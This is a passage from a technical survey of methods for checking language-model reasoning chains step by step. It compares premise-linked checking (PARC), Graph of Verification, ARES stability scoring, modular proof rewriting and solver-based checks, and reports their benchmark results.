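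Planted errors were also much easier to handle than natural ones. With PARC, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in the corrupted GSM8K chains but only 65% in the chains where Llama had made its own mistakes. The averages combine both kinds of chain with the right-answer chains, so they are a poor guide to how well PARC handles natural errors.

### False alarms spread through the graph

PARC was usually worse than prefix checking at recognizing correct work. On MATH chains with a right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% with prefix checking to 92% with PARC. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96% to 78%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 91% to 51%. For the 8B model, this loss outweighed any improvement on other chains, and its overall score on MATH dropped from 60% to 55%.

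When Llama 3.1 8B used o1-preview's links in place of its own, it scored 56%, still below prefix checking. Bad links therefore don't seem to be the main cause of the shortfall, and the model must have judged the steps poorly.

The graph makes those false alarms worse. Suppose a chain has six correct steps, each relying on the one before, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of steps. After a false alarm, the program labels every later step a propagated error. On average, 16% of the steps are mislabeled. A false-alarm rate of about one in five would be enough to produce the 51% that Llama 3.1 8B scored.

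The other models also did about as well with their own links as with o1-preview's. GPT-4o scored 80% on GSM8K with its own links and 79% with o1-preview's. Its largest gap was on MetaMathQA, where it scored 79% with its own and 83% with o1-preview's. On these chains, better links would help less than a better checker. That may not be true of longer or more branched chains, where the question and the previous step contain a smaller share of a step's premises.

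### Links between sub-questions

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested links outside mathematics in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, using questions that require several facts in sequence. For example, a model has to identify a composer's home country before it can find out when that country joined the European Union. Each sub-question is a node, and a link means that one sub-question depends on the answer to another.

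The main test used 2,417 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, most with two or three sub-questions and none with more than four. In the setting closest to PARC, the model received the sub-questions, their correct answers and the source paragraphs, and had to supply only the links. Llama 3.1 70B got every link right in 78% of the graphs, GPT-5 in 97% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 99%.

Llama's most common mistake, found in 19% of its graphs, was replacing a link to an intermediate sub-question with one straight to the final question. This resembles the indirect dependencies that GPT-4o accepted in dyadic mapping, but Llama also omits the true link, so the mistake lowers recall as well as precision.

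Some apparent failures came from the prompt. Qwen3-8B produced disconnected graphs in 47% of cases because it copied the pattern of the example in the prompt. With a different template, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.81 to about 0.92. A low score for link recovery may therefore be due as much to the template as to the model.

The frontier models' high scores are encouraging, but they come from an easy version of the task, with tiny graphs, clean sub-questions, and only correct answers. A chain that needs checking may have none of these advantages.

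In a harder setting, where the models also had to break down the question themselves, GPT-5 recovered 81% of the reference links and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89%. Claude's figure fell from 92% with two sub-questions to 81% with four, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 78% to 34%. These scores reflect both how well a model breaks down the question and how well it links the parts, since it can't link a sub-question it never wrote. They also give too little credit to valid alternatives, because a question can have more than one good breakdown.

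Liu, Fu and Wu then measured how much wrong links affect two methods that use them. They took 446 questions where Llama 3.1 70B had produced a valid graph with at least one wrong link. One method put the graph in the prompt as extra context. The other used it to decide which earlier answers to pass to each sub-question, and combined the results into a confidence for the final answer. When Llama's links replaced the correct ones, the first method's answer score barely changed, going from 0.622 to 0.620, while the second's fell from 0.657 to 0.599.

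PARC is more like the second method, because its links determine what the checker is given and where errors spread. A graph can do harm even if it passes every formal test, with no cycles and a path from every node to the final answer.

### Do models agree on the graph?

Reference graphs are expensive to produce, so some researchers measure whether different models extract the same structure. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) had a Gemini model and a GPT model each draw a reasoning graph for 6,550 problems. The two graphs had the same depth (the longest path) in 65.6% of cases and the same width (the most steps on one level) in 59.6%. Graphs that match on both measures can still have different links.

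Not every disagreement is a mistake, though this result looks much worse than those on PERL. Two human auditors compared pairs of graphs without knowing which model had produced each one. Of the 20 pairs that differed in depth, one auditor preferred one graph over the other in only two, and rated both graphs acceptable or both inadequate in the other 18.

The rules for drawing links also differ between papers. *Beyond Context Length* forbids any dependency that another one already implies. If Ana's whole question is one node, this rule would remove the link from the question to the change, because a path already runs between them through the total. But the change also relies directly on the question, which contains the 50 dollars, and PARC keeps that link. A graph that is right under the first rule would therefore lose recall under PARC's, so scores from different papers aren't comparable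 unless the rules match.

*HPFA* (2026) reports higher agreement for a pipeline that splits solutions into small steps, merges equivalent steps from different solutions and extracts the dependencies. Qwen3-8B built the graphs, and its agreement with three other models ranged from 76% to 92%, depending on the stage and the model. Agreement was lowest on whether two differently worded steps meant the same thing.

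Models can also make the same mistake, so two people reviewed 50 of the finished graphs, with a strict pass rate of 88%. This is reassuring about the graphs as a whole, but a graph can look reasonable to a reviewer and still lack a link that a checker needs.

### A confidence for each link

PARC either links a premise to a step or doesn't, so a link the model guessed counts the same as one it was sure of. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, instead ask the model for its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the step uses each premise. The model should give 1 when the step states the premise or plainly applies it, give a lower value when the link is only implied, and omit the link if its confidence is below 0.3.

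CRAFT samples five chains for the same problem, extracts a graph from each and merges them. The weight of a link in one chain is 0.7 times the model's confidence plus 0.3 times the word overlap between the two steps. CRAFT adds up a link's weights across the chains, divides by five and drops the link if the result is below 0.3. It then writes a new chain from the remaining graph.

Even a confident link must appear in several chains for CRAFT to keep it. Suppose a link has a confidence of 0.9 and a word overlap of 0.2 wherever it appears, which gives a weight of 0.69. CRAFT keeps the link if it appears in three of the five chains, where its final weight is 0.41, but drops it if it appears in only two, where its final weight is 0.28.

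The weighting seems to matter. On competition mathematics, using the extracted links without the weighting lowered final-answer accuracy by 13 points for GPT-5.4-nano and nearly 16 for o4-mini. This suggests the raw links are noisy. But the weighting combines the model's confidence with word overlap and agreement between chains, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of confidence alone.

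Ling, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the extracted graphs with human-annotated ones. They also point out that the same family of models writes the chains and extracts the links, so both could share a mistake. The consensus rule would be poorly suited to checking a single chain because it discards anything unusual, which could include a correct step that the other four chains missed.

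*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B to label every pair of steps, as in dyadic mapping, but gives each link a strength from 0 to 10 and a type. The type records whether one step follows from another, uses it as background, comments on it, repeats it, or plans or checks the reasoning, and it can also be "none". Only some of these are premise links in PARC's sense. A comment such as "that looks right" refers to an earlier step but isn't a conclusion drawn from it, and the two could easily be confused if the model were asked only whether one step relies on another.

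### The nearest thing to a replication

The models in the PERL experiments are now old, and an obvious follow-up is to run the same test on current ones. The closest published work is *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), which describes ReasonDiag, a tool built to help people find errors in the traces of reasoning models. ReasonDiag uses GPT-5 and takes its aggregative mapping from PARC, but it replaces PARC's error checks with a fact-checking program that looks up claims on the web and a logic solver that tests whether each step follows from its premises.

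The test set had 13 long traces, with 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim. Human annotators labelled the errors. ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt that asked for a yes or no on each sentence. But only 31% of the sentences ReasonDiag flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for the simple prompt, and its F1 score was lower (0.39 against 0.47).

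Like PERL, ReasonDiag finds more errors but also raises more false alarms, though the premise links may have little to do with this. ReasonDiag is designed to favour recall. It flags a claim as a factual error if the web search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence, and its solver rejects any step that leaves an assumption unstated, which is very common in ordinary reasoning.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues also did not score GPT-5's links separately. They justify the mapping by citing PARC's 90% recall, which was measured on chains of about seven steps, but their own traces each had 28 to 154 checkable sentences.

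## How much of the chain should the checker see?

Premise-only checking leaves out irrelevant text, but if a link is missing, it can also leave out a necessary premise. Prefix checking avoids this problem by giving the checker everything that came before, including any mistakes.

The results so far favour showing the checker only a step's premises. GPT-3.5 checked Natural Program chains more accurately when it saw only the cited premises, and PARC usually beat prefix checking on PERL. The risk is that some premise links will be missing. Even at 97% recall, more than a quarter of chains would lack a link, and a checker that insisted on every premise would reject all of those chains. Mukherjee and colleagues add that a missing premise also harms every later step that relies on the affected one. The actual harm is probably smaller than this suggests, because PARC always supplies the question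 and the checker can often work out the missing premise itself.

### Step size and context are separate choices

*Graph of Verification* (GoV; Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose how much text to judge at once, from a single equation to a paragraph or a whole lemma. The user can separately choose how much earlier text to supply, from the direct premises to everything that has passed so far, so that both settings suit the material. Natural Program and PARC make these two decisions together, combining small steps with minimal context.

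GoV treats the trace as a step graph and puts the steps in a *topological order*, in which every step comes after all its premises. Ana's four steps have two such orders, because the model can price the pens or the notebooks first. The user can then group steps into *node blocks*. The steps in a block must be consecutive in the chosen order, so that no block relies on a later one, and they must form a complete unit, such as a paragraph or a lemma.

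A block's premises are the premises of all its steps, minus any that are inside the block. If steps 7 and 8 (the total and the change) form one block, its premises are the cost of the pens, the cost of the notebooks and the 50 dollars. The total is no longer a premise because it is inside the block. If the whole chain is one block, GoV becomes whole-chain checking.

GoV accepts a unit only if it has already accepted all the unit's premises and the checker judges the unit correct. The checker must see those premises and may also see any other accepted earlier unit. GoV stops at the first unit it rejects and reports that unit as faulty.

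Halting keeps known errors out of later calls. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which studies how to learn a checker, builds the same condition into its definition of prefix checking. The checker judges the last step of a partial chain and can assume that all the earlier steps are correct. In practice, this assumption holds only if the checker has caught every earlier error. One of GoV's prompts puts the earlier text under the heading "Correct Preceding Steps", so if the checker misses an error, every later call presents it as correct.

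Halting also leaves the rest of the chain unjudged. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a runner starts a race in first place, falls back 5 places, moves ahead 2, falls behind 3 and moves ahead 1. The model correctly puts her in 6th place after the first change, but then treats moving ahead as adding to her position number, so it puts her 8th, then 11th, then 12th. Placing her 8th and 12th are local errors, and placing her 11th is a propagated error. A checker that halts at 8th never reaches the second local error, which someone repairing the solution would need to find, though someone deciding whether to trust the answer would not.

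### Adding one pair at a time

The first experiment by Fang and colleagues used a task with an obvious graph. The task starts with a row of four-digit numbers. Adding each pair of neighbours gives the next row, and this continues until one number is left, forming a triangle. Triangles that start with two, four, six and eight numbers need 1, 6, 15 and 28 additions respectively. The experiment used 500 triangles of each size, each with a 50% chance of containing a sum with one wrong digit.

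GoV checked each addition in a separate call that contained only that equation, which already includes its two premises. The baseline checked the whole chain, with instructions to examine every equation. The scores below use an unusual form of F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions that the checker accepted and the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error.

| Model and method | 1 addition | 6 additions | 15 additions | 28 additions |
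|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole-chain | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GoV | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, whole-chain | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GoV | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

With a single addition, the 72B model did slightly better with the whole-chain prompt than with GoV. With 28 additions, whole-chain checking scored about half as high as GoV. Fang and colleagues found that the model wasn't really checking the equations in the whole-chain condition, although its written output seemed to go through them one by one.

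The 72B model's score of 98.1 is high enough for the strict rule that every step must pass. If its mistakes were independent, a model with that score on 28 additions would wrongly reject at most about one correct sum in 700.

This is strong evidence for judging sums separately, but weaker evidence for hiding the rest of the chain. Fang and colleagues didn't test separate calls that included all the earlier sums. The separate calls also let the checker write much more. With Qwen2.5-32B, they produced about 18 times as much output as the whole-chain calls.

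The errors also suited a checker that sees only the new equation, because each was a wrong digit in a sum and so was visible in the equation itself. That checker would have missed the error if a model had copied 19,892 into the next row as 19,982 and then added it correctly.

### Whole paragraphs with everything before them

The second experiment uses ordinary solutions from *ProcessBench* (2025), a benchmark in which humans marked the first wrong paragraph of each model-written solution. Fang and colleagues tested 400 solutions to GSM8K problems, 1,000 to MATH problems and 1,000 to olympiad problems.

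For this kind of prose, Fang and colleagues reversed both settings. They treated each paragraph as a block and showed the checker the question and the full text of every paragraph that had passed. They argue that loose prose is hard to split into single inferences and that models can't reliably extract the premises. Paragraphs keep related sentences together, and supplying all the verified text avoids the risk of leaving something out.

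In this setup, GoV doesn't use premise links. It does prefix checking, comparing each paragraph in order with everything before it and stopping at the first failure. The table below compares it with whole-chain checking and PARC. All figures are percentages except the F1 scores, which Fang and colleagues calculate as before.

| Model and method | GSM8K, F1 | MATH, sound solutions accepted | MATH, first error found | MATH, F1 |
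|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole-chain | 47.3 | 63.8 | 23.7 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PARC | 47.0 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GoV | 58.0 | 80.7 | 41.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole-chain | 59.8 | 95.6 | 33.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, PARC | 70.0 | 86.9 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GoV | 78.1 | 89.1 | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, whole-chain | 75.6 | 91.9 | 45.3 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, PARC | 74.1 | 86.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
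| Qwen2.5-72B, GoV | 80.3 | 90.3 | 64.4 | 75.2 |

GoV beat PARC in all six comparisons, by 6 to 12 points. Fang and colleagues attribute this to PARC's fragile premise extraction. That is plausible for the 7B model, which found only about 60% of the labelled links in PERL. With PARC, it rejected more than half of the sound MATH solutions but found almost as many first errors as it did with GoV. We would expect this pattern if missing premises were causing false alarms.

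For the larger models, the explanation is less convincing. They accepted nearly as many sound MATH solutions with PARC as with GoV, and most of the difference between the methods was in the errors they found. On PERL, replacing a large model's links with o1-preview's also made little difference. The prompts could be responsible instead. Fang and colleagues took PARC's scores from its public rebuttal because the code wasn't available, so the two methods didn't run under matched conditions.

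Another limitation is that Fang and colleagues tested only two of the four combinations of step size and context. They tested single equations with minimal context on one task and paragraphs with all the verified text on another. Testing paragraphs with only their premises as context would have shown whether step size or context mattered.

A form of prefix checking did best here, although prefix checking had lost in the earlier experiments, and it is unclear why. Halting may explain part of the difference, because the checkers in the earlier experiments saw any mistakes already in the chain. But it can't be the only reason, since GPT-3.5 also rejected about a third of the sound chains, which had no earlier mistakes. The newer models may be harder to distract. With GoV, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 98.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions with all the earlier paragraphs in view.

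Long solutions were harder to check. On the olympiad problems, GoV raised Qwen2.5-32B's F1 from 35.9 to 65.2, but the share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 90.0% to 79.9%. For Llama 3.3 70B, that share fell from 90.0% to 64.6%. Even when the checker sees much of the chain, one false alarm is enough to reject a solution.

None of the models in this experiment was a reasoning model. *ProcessBench* had found that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was a better critic than the best open model, which was about level with GPT-4o. A checker that works through a solution at length before giving a verdict may gain less from having the solution split up, but Fang and colleagues didn't test this.

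### Leaving out claims that may be wrong

GoV stops when it finds an error. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, which continues past the error and is designed to keep it out of later calls to the checker. ARES maintains a pool of claims for the checker to use as premises. Each new claim enters the pool with the probability that the claims already there entail it.

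An *entailment model* estimates that probability. In the main experiments, this is a language model that picks one of seven labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program converts the label to a number between 0 and 1. ARES doesn't need premise links, because it removes doubtful claims and leaves irrelevant ones in place.

Suppose the question supplies n base claims, C₁ to Cₙ, and the model derives m more. For the k-th derived claim, a list α of zeros and ones records which of the n + k − 1 earlier claims are in the pool. C(α) is the resulting pool, and E(C(α), H) is the entailment model's probability that the pool entails a claim H. The *stability score* of the k-th derived claim is its average entailment probability over all possible pools, weighted by how likely each pool is:

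τₖ = Σ E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ) × Pr[α], summed over all α in {0, 1}ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻¹

Each base claim has a prior probability pᵢ of being sound, so the probability of a particular selection of base claims is:

Pr[α₁, …, αₙ] = Π pᵢ^(αᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ), multiplied over i = 1 to n

For each derived claim, ARES multiplies this by E if the claim is in the pool and by 1 − E if it isn't. The number of possible pools doubles with every claim, so ARES estimates the scores by sampling:

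1. Start N separate pools, and add each base claim to each pool with probability pᵢ.
2. Take the next derived claim. For each pool, ask the entailment model how likely it is that the pool entails the claim.
3. Average the N answers to get the claim's stability score.
4. Add the claim to each pool with the probability found for that pool, then return to step 2.

For any positive ε and δ, a theorem guarantees that if the number of samples N is at least ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²), then with probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimated scores are within ε of their exact values.

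The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value. The chance that a single score is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). With m scores, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most m times this bound, and setting 2me^(−2Nε²) equal to δ and solving for N gives the formula. Ten derived claims with ε = δ = 0.1 need 265 samples.

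This guarantee covers only sampling error, which is the gap between the estimate and the score that the same entailment model would give if ARES went through every pool. If the entailment model accepts bad arithmetic, a false claim still gets a high score, even when the estimate is precise.

### Ana's change under ARES

In the faulty version of Ana's chain, step 5 puts the cost of the pens at 15 dollars. Suppose the entailment model gives this step a probability of 0.1 and makes no other mistakes. All the statements in the question have a prior of 1.

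Step 5 scores 0.1 and enters about a tenth of the pools. Step 6, the notebooks, scores 1 because it relies only on the question. Step 7 gives the total as 25 dollars. This follows in the pools that contain the 15 dollars and is unsupported in the others, so its score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Step 7 then enters the same tenth of the pools, and step 8 also scores 0.1.

A prefix checker's input always includes the 15. It may pass both later steps, since 15 + 10 = 25 and 50 − 25 = 25. ARES separates the affected steps from the unaffected one, as PARC does by following premise links.

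The example works because the entailment model gives 0 to a step that has lost its premise. But one of the seven labels is "neutral", which counts as 0.5. If the model labeled such steps "neutral", step 7 would score 0.55 and step 8 would score 0.775, so the error would seem to fade as the chain went on.

Doubts about sound steps also build up. Suppose every step in a chain relies on the one before and scores 0.95 when that premise is in the pool and 0 when it isn't. The tenth step would score 0.60 and the fiftieth 0.08, though both are sound. You et al. use labelled examples to choose a separate cut-off between sound and unsound steps for each dataset. This can compensate for a general drop in scores, but if scores fall this steeply, a single cut-off can't suit both the start and the end of a long chain.

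### Where ARES does better

The table gives macro-F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. In the question-only method, the checker sees the base claims but none of the earlier steps.

| Benchmark | ARES | Whole-chain | Prefix | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.619 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.428 | 0.589 |
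| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.484 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.699 | 0.594 |

The large advantage is on ClaimTrees, a synthetic dataset that You and colleagues built to contain propagated errors. Its chains apply made-up rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". The researchers remove one rule that the chain uses, and every claim from that point on counts as unsound.

In one example, the chain uses a missing rule to get from AZ to SG, then a real rule to get from SG to C6. ARES and the prefix checker both reject the first step. The prefix checker gives the second step a score of 1.00 because SG now appears in the text, while ARES gives it 0.00.

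Prefix checking does worse as more propagated errors follow the first mistake. In a separate test of chain length, its score fell from 0.673 on 5-step chains to 0.340 on 50-step chains, while ARES scored 0.873 on the short chains and 0.890 on the long ones. When You and colleagues inserted invalid steps that no later step relied on, prefix checking and whole-chain checking did about as well as ARES. So ARES's advantage comes mainly from handling propagated errors, as PARC's did on the wrong-answer chains in PERL. You and colleagues didn't compare ARES with PARC or any other method that follows links, so it isn't clear that doing well on ClaimTrees requires sampling.

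In another test bearing on distraction, You et al. widened the reasoning trees by adding irrelevant sources or deepened them by lengthening the paths. Prefix checking scored 0.863 on trees with three sources and a depth of three, 0.799 when the number of sources increased to five, and 0.761 when the depth increased to five instead. You et al. concluded that propagated errors are a bigger problem than irrelevant claims, but the scores varied a lot between parts of the data, so these differences are weak evidence.

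CaptainCookRecipes applies the same idea to cooking. You et al. leave out an ingredient, which makes every step that needs it unsound, along with every step that depends on those. In an omelette recipe with no coriander, the prefix checker rejected chopping the coriander and adding it to the bowl, but accepted the later steps of frying the tomatoes and serving the omelette. ARES correctly rejected these later steps too, because the recipe's rules allow them only after the coriander has been added to the bowl.

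On PRMBench, whole-chain checking scored 0.643 and ARES 0.640, a difference well within the variation between test runs. According to DebugML, the research group's website, the scores are close because PRMBench chains have only about 10 claims and few of their errors involve several premises. A single call can handle chains like these, and ARES has few propagated errors to catch.

Prefix checking comes close to ARES on DeltaBench for a different reason. According to DebugML, DeltaBench's labels reliably mark the first error but don't consistently count propagated errors as unsound, so a method that rejects propagated errors gets little credit and sometimes loses points. The chains are also long, which You et al. think is why whole-chain checking does so badly there.

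ARES scores an average of 0.721 over the four benchmarks, 8.2 points above the average for the best alternative on each. About 85% of this gain comes from ClaimTrees, so the average gain is a poor guide to what ARES would add on natural chains, where You and colleagues themselves say propagation is limited.

ARES's performance also depends heavily on the entailment model. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees. On PRMBench it scored 0.636, compared with 0.675 for whole-chain checking. You et al. found that Qwen3-4B often accepted the next claim whatever it was, and ARES can't keep out an error that the entailment model accepts.

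A process reward model, which is trained to rate individual steps, scored 0.594 on 10-step ClaimTrees chains when used in the normal way, 0.715 as a prefix checker and 0.733 with ARES. On PRMBench, which is close to what the model was trained for, normal use scored 0.749, slightly better than the 0.736 it got with either of the other methods.

The last step's stability score depends on what came before it, which gives it a practical advantage over a prefix checker's score. You and colleagues took pairs of PRMBench chains, one correct and one altered, and tried to pick the correct one from the last step's score alone. ARES succeeded in 66% of cases and prefix checking in 24%. Prefix checking probably scored below 50% because it often gave both last steps the same score. When they used the average score over all steps instead, prefix checking did better than ARES, with 79% compared with 73%.

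### Writing the context into each part

Another option is to rewrite the argument so that each part contains the context it needs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn a proof into modules, each stating its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

One graph records which modules use the conclusions of others. A second structure records scope, so that a definition made for a whole section applies to every claim inside it. When the checker judges a module, it sees the module's own premises and any inherited from its scope. It also sees the premises and conclusions of the modules that this one uses, but not their proofs.

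In one example, a lemma in an olympiad proof establishes that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero elements have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since a set could contain 1 and −2. The checker could see the exact wording of the earlier lemma and rejected the later one.

Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to compare this modular method with whole-proof checking. On Hard2Verify, which has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the errors, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, the modular method also found more of the errors. This fits the idea that a narrower view helps more as the text gets longer.

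The result doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the method also adds a rewriting stage and a final stage that separates serious errors from trivial ones. During rewriting, the model may repair or distort the proof without flagging the change. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional loop that compares the new version with the original and patches any differences.

### Errors that no isolated check can see

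Some errors aren't in any single step. Suppose a question asks for all integers whose square is 9. The chain calculates that 3 × 3 = 9, concludes that 3 is a solution, and gives 3 as the answer. Each step is true and follows from its premises, but the chain has missed −3. If a step had stated that 3 is the only solution, a checker could reject it as unsupported. Without such a step, the checker would have to notice that the question asks for all solutions and find the missing one itself.

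Contradictions between distant steps can also go unnoticed. If the question is consistent and every step follows from it, the chain can't contradict itself. But a chain can make assumptions and define symbols, and these can clash. Suppose a solution begins by letting n be the number of pupils and works out that their tickets cost 5n dollars. Much later, it lets n be the number of buses, finds that n = 3, and concludes that the tickets cost 15 dollars. If the checker sees only the premises "the tickets cost 5n dollars" and "n = 3", the last step looks correct.

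A prefix checker sees both definitions, but it still has to detect the conflict. Barkallah and colleagues let each module inherit from only one parent scope, to keep it from picking up conflicting definitions from two places. This works only if the rewriting stage records the scopes correctly.

A checker can catch some misreadings of the question if it is given the question. GPT-3.5 missed the error about Melanie's pennies when it checked a step without the question. PARC's logic check and GoV's paragraph check both include the question. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, Mario needs snowshoes for 6 sled dogs with four legs each, at 12 dollars a pair. The solution assumes that a pair covers one leg, which gives 24 pairs. The whole-chain checker accepted this, but GoV rejected the paragraph that made the assumption.

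An overlooked fact, such as a coupon in Ana's question, is harder to find than a misread one, because no step mentions it. Some of Fang and colleagues' worked examples end with an extra check of whether the conclusion fully answers the question. But if the checker sees only the question and the conclusion, "28 dollars", it has to solve the problem again to notice the coupon.

A chain can also follow a bad plan without making a mistake in any step. When Mukherjee and colleagues had o1-preview label PERL, their instructions included two kinds of error that apply to a whole chain. A "planning error" is an approach that can't work, such as solving for the wrong variable, and "missing steps" means the chain never reaches a final answer. PARC's three checking stages don't test for either, and the published accuracy figures cover only errors in individual steps.

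A checker that reads the whole chain has all the text it needs to find these errors, but it may still miss them. GPT-3.5 accepted nearly all the flawed chains it read in full. It might work better to check the steps separately, then prompt the checker once with the whole chain and ask only about missing cases, conflicting assumptions and whether the answer fits the question. None of these experiments tested that combination.

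## What can be checked without a language model once premises are cited?

Language models have done nearly all the checking of steps so far, and they make mistakes. When each step cites its premises by number, as in Natural Program, ordinary code can check the citations. If someone also translates the step into formal logic, a solver can test whether it follows from its premises.

### Checks on the citations alone

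Four checks need only the numbers:

- Every cited number exists.
- No step cites itself or a later step, which also rules out cycles.
- The citations connect the final answer to the question.
- Every statement and step contributes to the final answer. The program lists any that don't.

For the last two checks, the program starts at the final step and follows the citations backwards. In Ana's chain, it starts at step 8 (the change) and reaches all four statements and the other three steps, so nothing is unused.

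If step 7 cited a nonexistent step 9, the first check would fail. If it cited step 8, which comes later, the second check would fail. If step 8 cited only the 50 dollars, the answer would still connect to the question, but statements 1 to 3 and steps 5 to 7 would appear on the unused list. The list can also reveal some wrong citations. If step 5 cited the price of notebooks when it worked out the cost of the pens, no step would cite the price of pens, so that price would appear on the list.

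But if the model swapped the two prices, so that each step cited the wrong one, the chain would pass all four checks. It would also pass if step 5 put the cost of the pens at 15 dollars, because these checks don't cover the content of the steps.

The list of unused statements can reveal one error that premise-only checking can't. If Ana's question includes the 2-dollar coupon and the model overlooks it, the coupon appears on the list, but only if it was numbered. Having a program number the question's sentences would therefore be safer than leaving it to the model. The list would also include harmless details, such as the shop's opening hours, so an unused statement is a reason to look again but doesn't prove there is an error.

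Current models rarely fail checks of this kind. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) extracted graphs from about 58,000 traces by four small open models and checked that each graph had valid references, a single conclusion, no cycles, and support for every step that isn't a given fact. Of these graphs, 95.3% passed without repair and another 4.3% passed after automatic repairs. Nearly all the repairs linked an unsupported step to the rest of the graph. This makes the graph valid in form, but the new link may not show a premise that the step relies on.

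A graph can pass structural checks even when most of its links are wrong. *ARCHE* (2025), a benchmark for extracting the reasoning in scientific papers, runs similar checks and sends any errors back to the model for another try. *PEARL* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 350 graphs from that benchmark, written by five models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even after structural repair, the graphs' reasoning links averaged only 0.339 in accuracy. This standard is stricter than for a plain premise link, because each link must also have the right type of inference.

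### A language model in the same role

A language model can also check structure. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) measured how well one does this. They started with human-annotated argument graphs of 112 short texts and planted one defect at a time, producing 404 defective graphs. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times.

| Planted defect | Found in all three reviews |
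|---|---|
| Missing field | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 100% |
| Reference to something that doesn't exist | 100% |
| Cycle | 97% |

The reviewer also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%) and changed its verdict between identical calls on 6.2% of them. Some of its objections arose because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. A review took about 2.8 seconds, compared with about a millisecond for the program. The program made no errors, because the defects were exactly the kinds it tests for.

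If only about 4% of graphs are defective, as in *Reasoning Consensus*, a false-alarm rate of 9.8% would make roughly two in three of the reviewer's objections wrong. The graphs in the study had only three to ten nodes, and a model may do worse on a graph with hundreds of steps.

Code can also miss errors, because it tests only the rules that someone has written down. In a second experiment, the model had to name each argument's type, but the format didn't list the permitted types. The model used an invalid type in 24 of 112 graphs, and the program had no rule to catch this.

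### Running the calculations

When a step contains a calculation, code can also run it. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a chain in a format where each step lists its premises and each calculation is an executable expression. Code then checks the premise references and runs the expressions, and a language model judges the deductions and anything code can't run.

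How much code can check depends on the subject. It checked 80.7% of the calculation steps in AIME problems and 62% to 71% in robot planning, but only 2.8% in stories where the model has to work out how two people are related. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the code with more language-model judgments, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

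Although parts of the full system are exact, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions from *ProcessBench* and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

### What a solver tests

A solver can go beyond arithmetic and test whether a step's premises *entail* its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The usual method is refutation. The program asserts the premises, denies the conclusion, and looks for any situation in which all of that holds. Here is step 7 of Ana's chain in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers:

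```
(declare-const pens Int)
(declare-const notebooks Int)
(declare-const total Int)
(assert (= pens 12))
(assert (= notebooks 10))
(assert (= total (+ pens notebooks)))
(assert (not (= total 22)))
(check-sat)
```

Z3, a widely used solver, would return "unsat" (unsatisfiable) because no values make all four assertions true. The premises therefore entail a total of 22 dollars.

To find out whether the premises contradict a conclusion, the program asserts the conclusion instead of its negation and runs the solver again. If both versions are satisfiable, the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. If neither is, the premises contradict each other. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so a checker has to rule this case out before it relies on an "unsat" result.

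The third assertion, that the total is the sum of the two costs, isn't among the premises step 7 cites. Human readers don't need it stated, but without it the solver could set the total to 40 and would report that the step doesn't follow.

### Checking each step as the model writes it

*LogicTrack* runs this test during generation. The prompt requires each step to have three parts:

- **Premises:** statements from the question or conclusions from earlier steps.
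- **Explanation:** background that links the wording, such as "a father is a parent". The prompt forbids using this part to fill a gap in the logic.
- **Derived fact:** the new conclusion.

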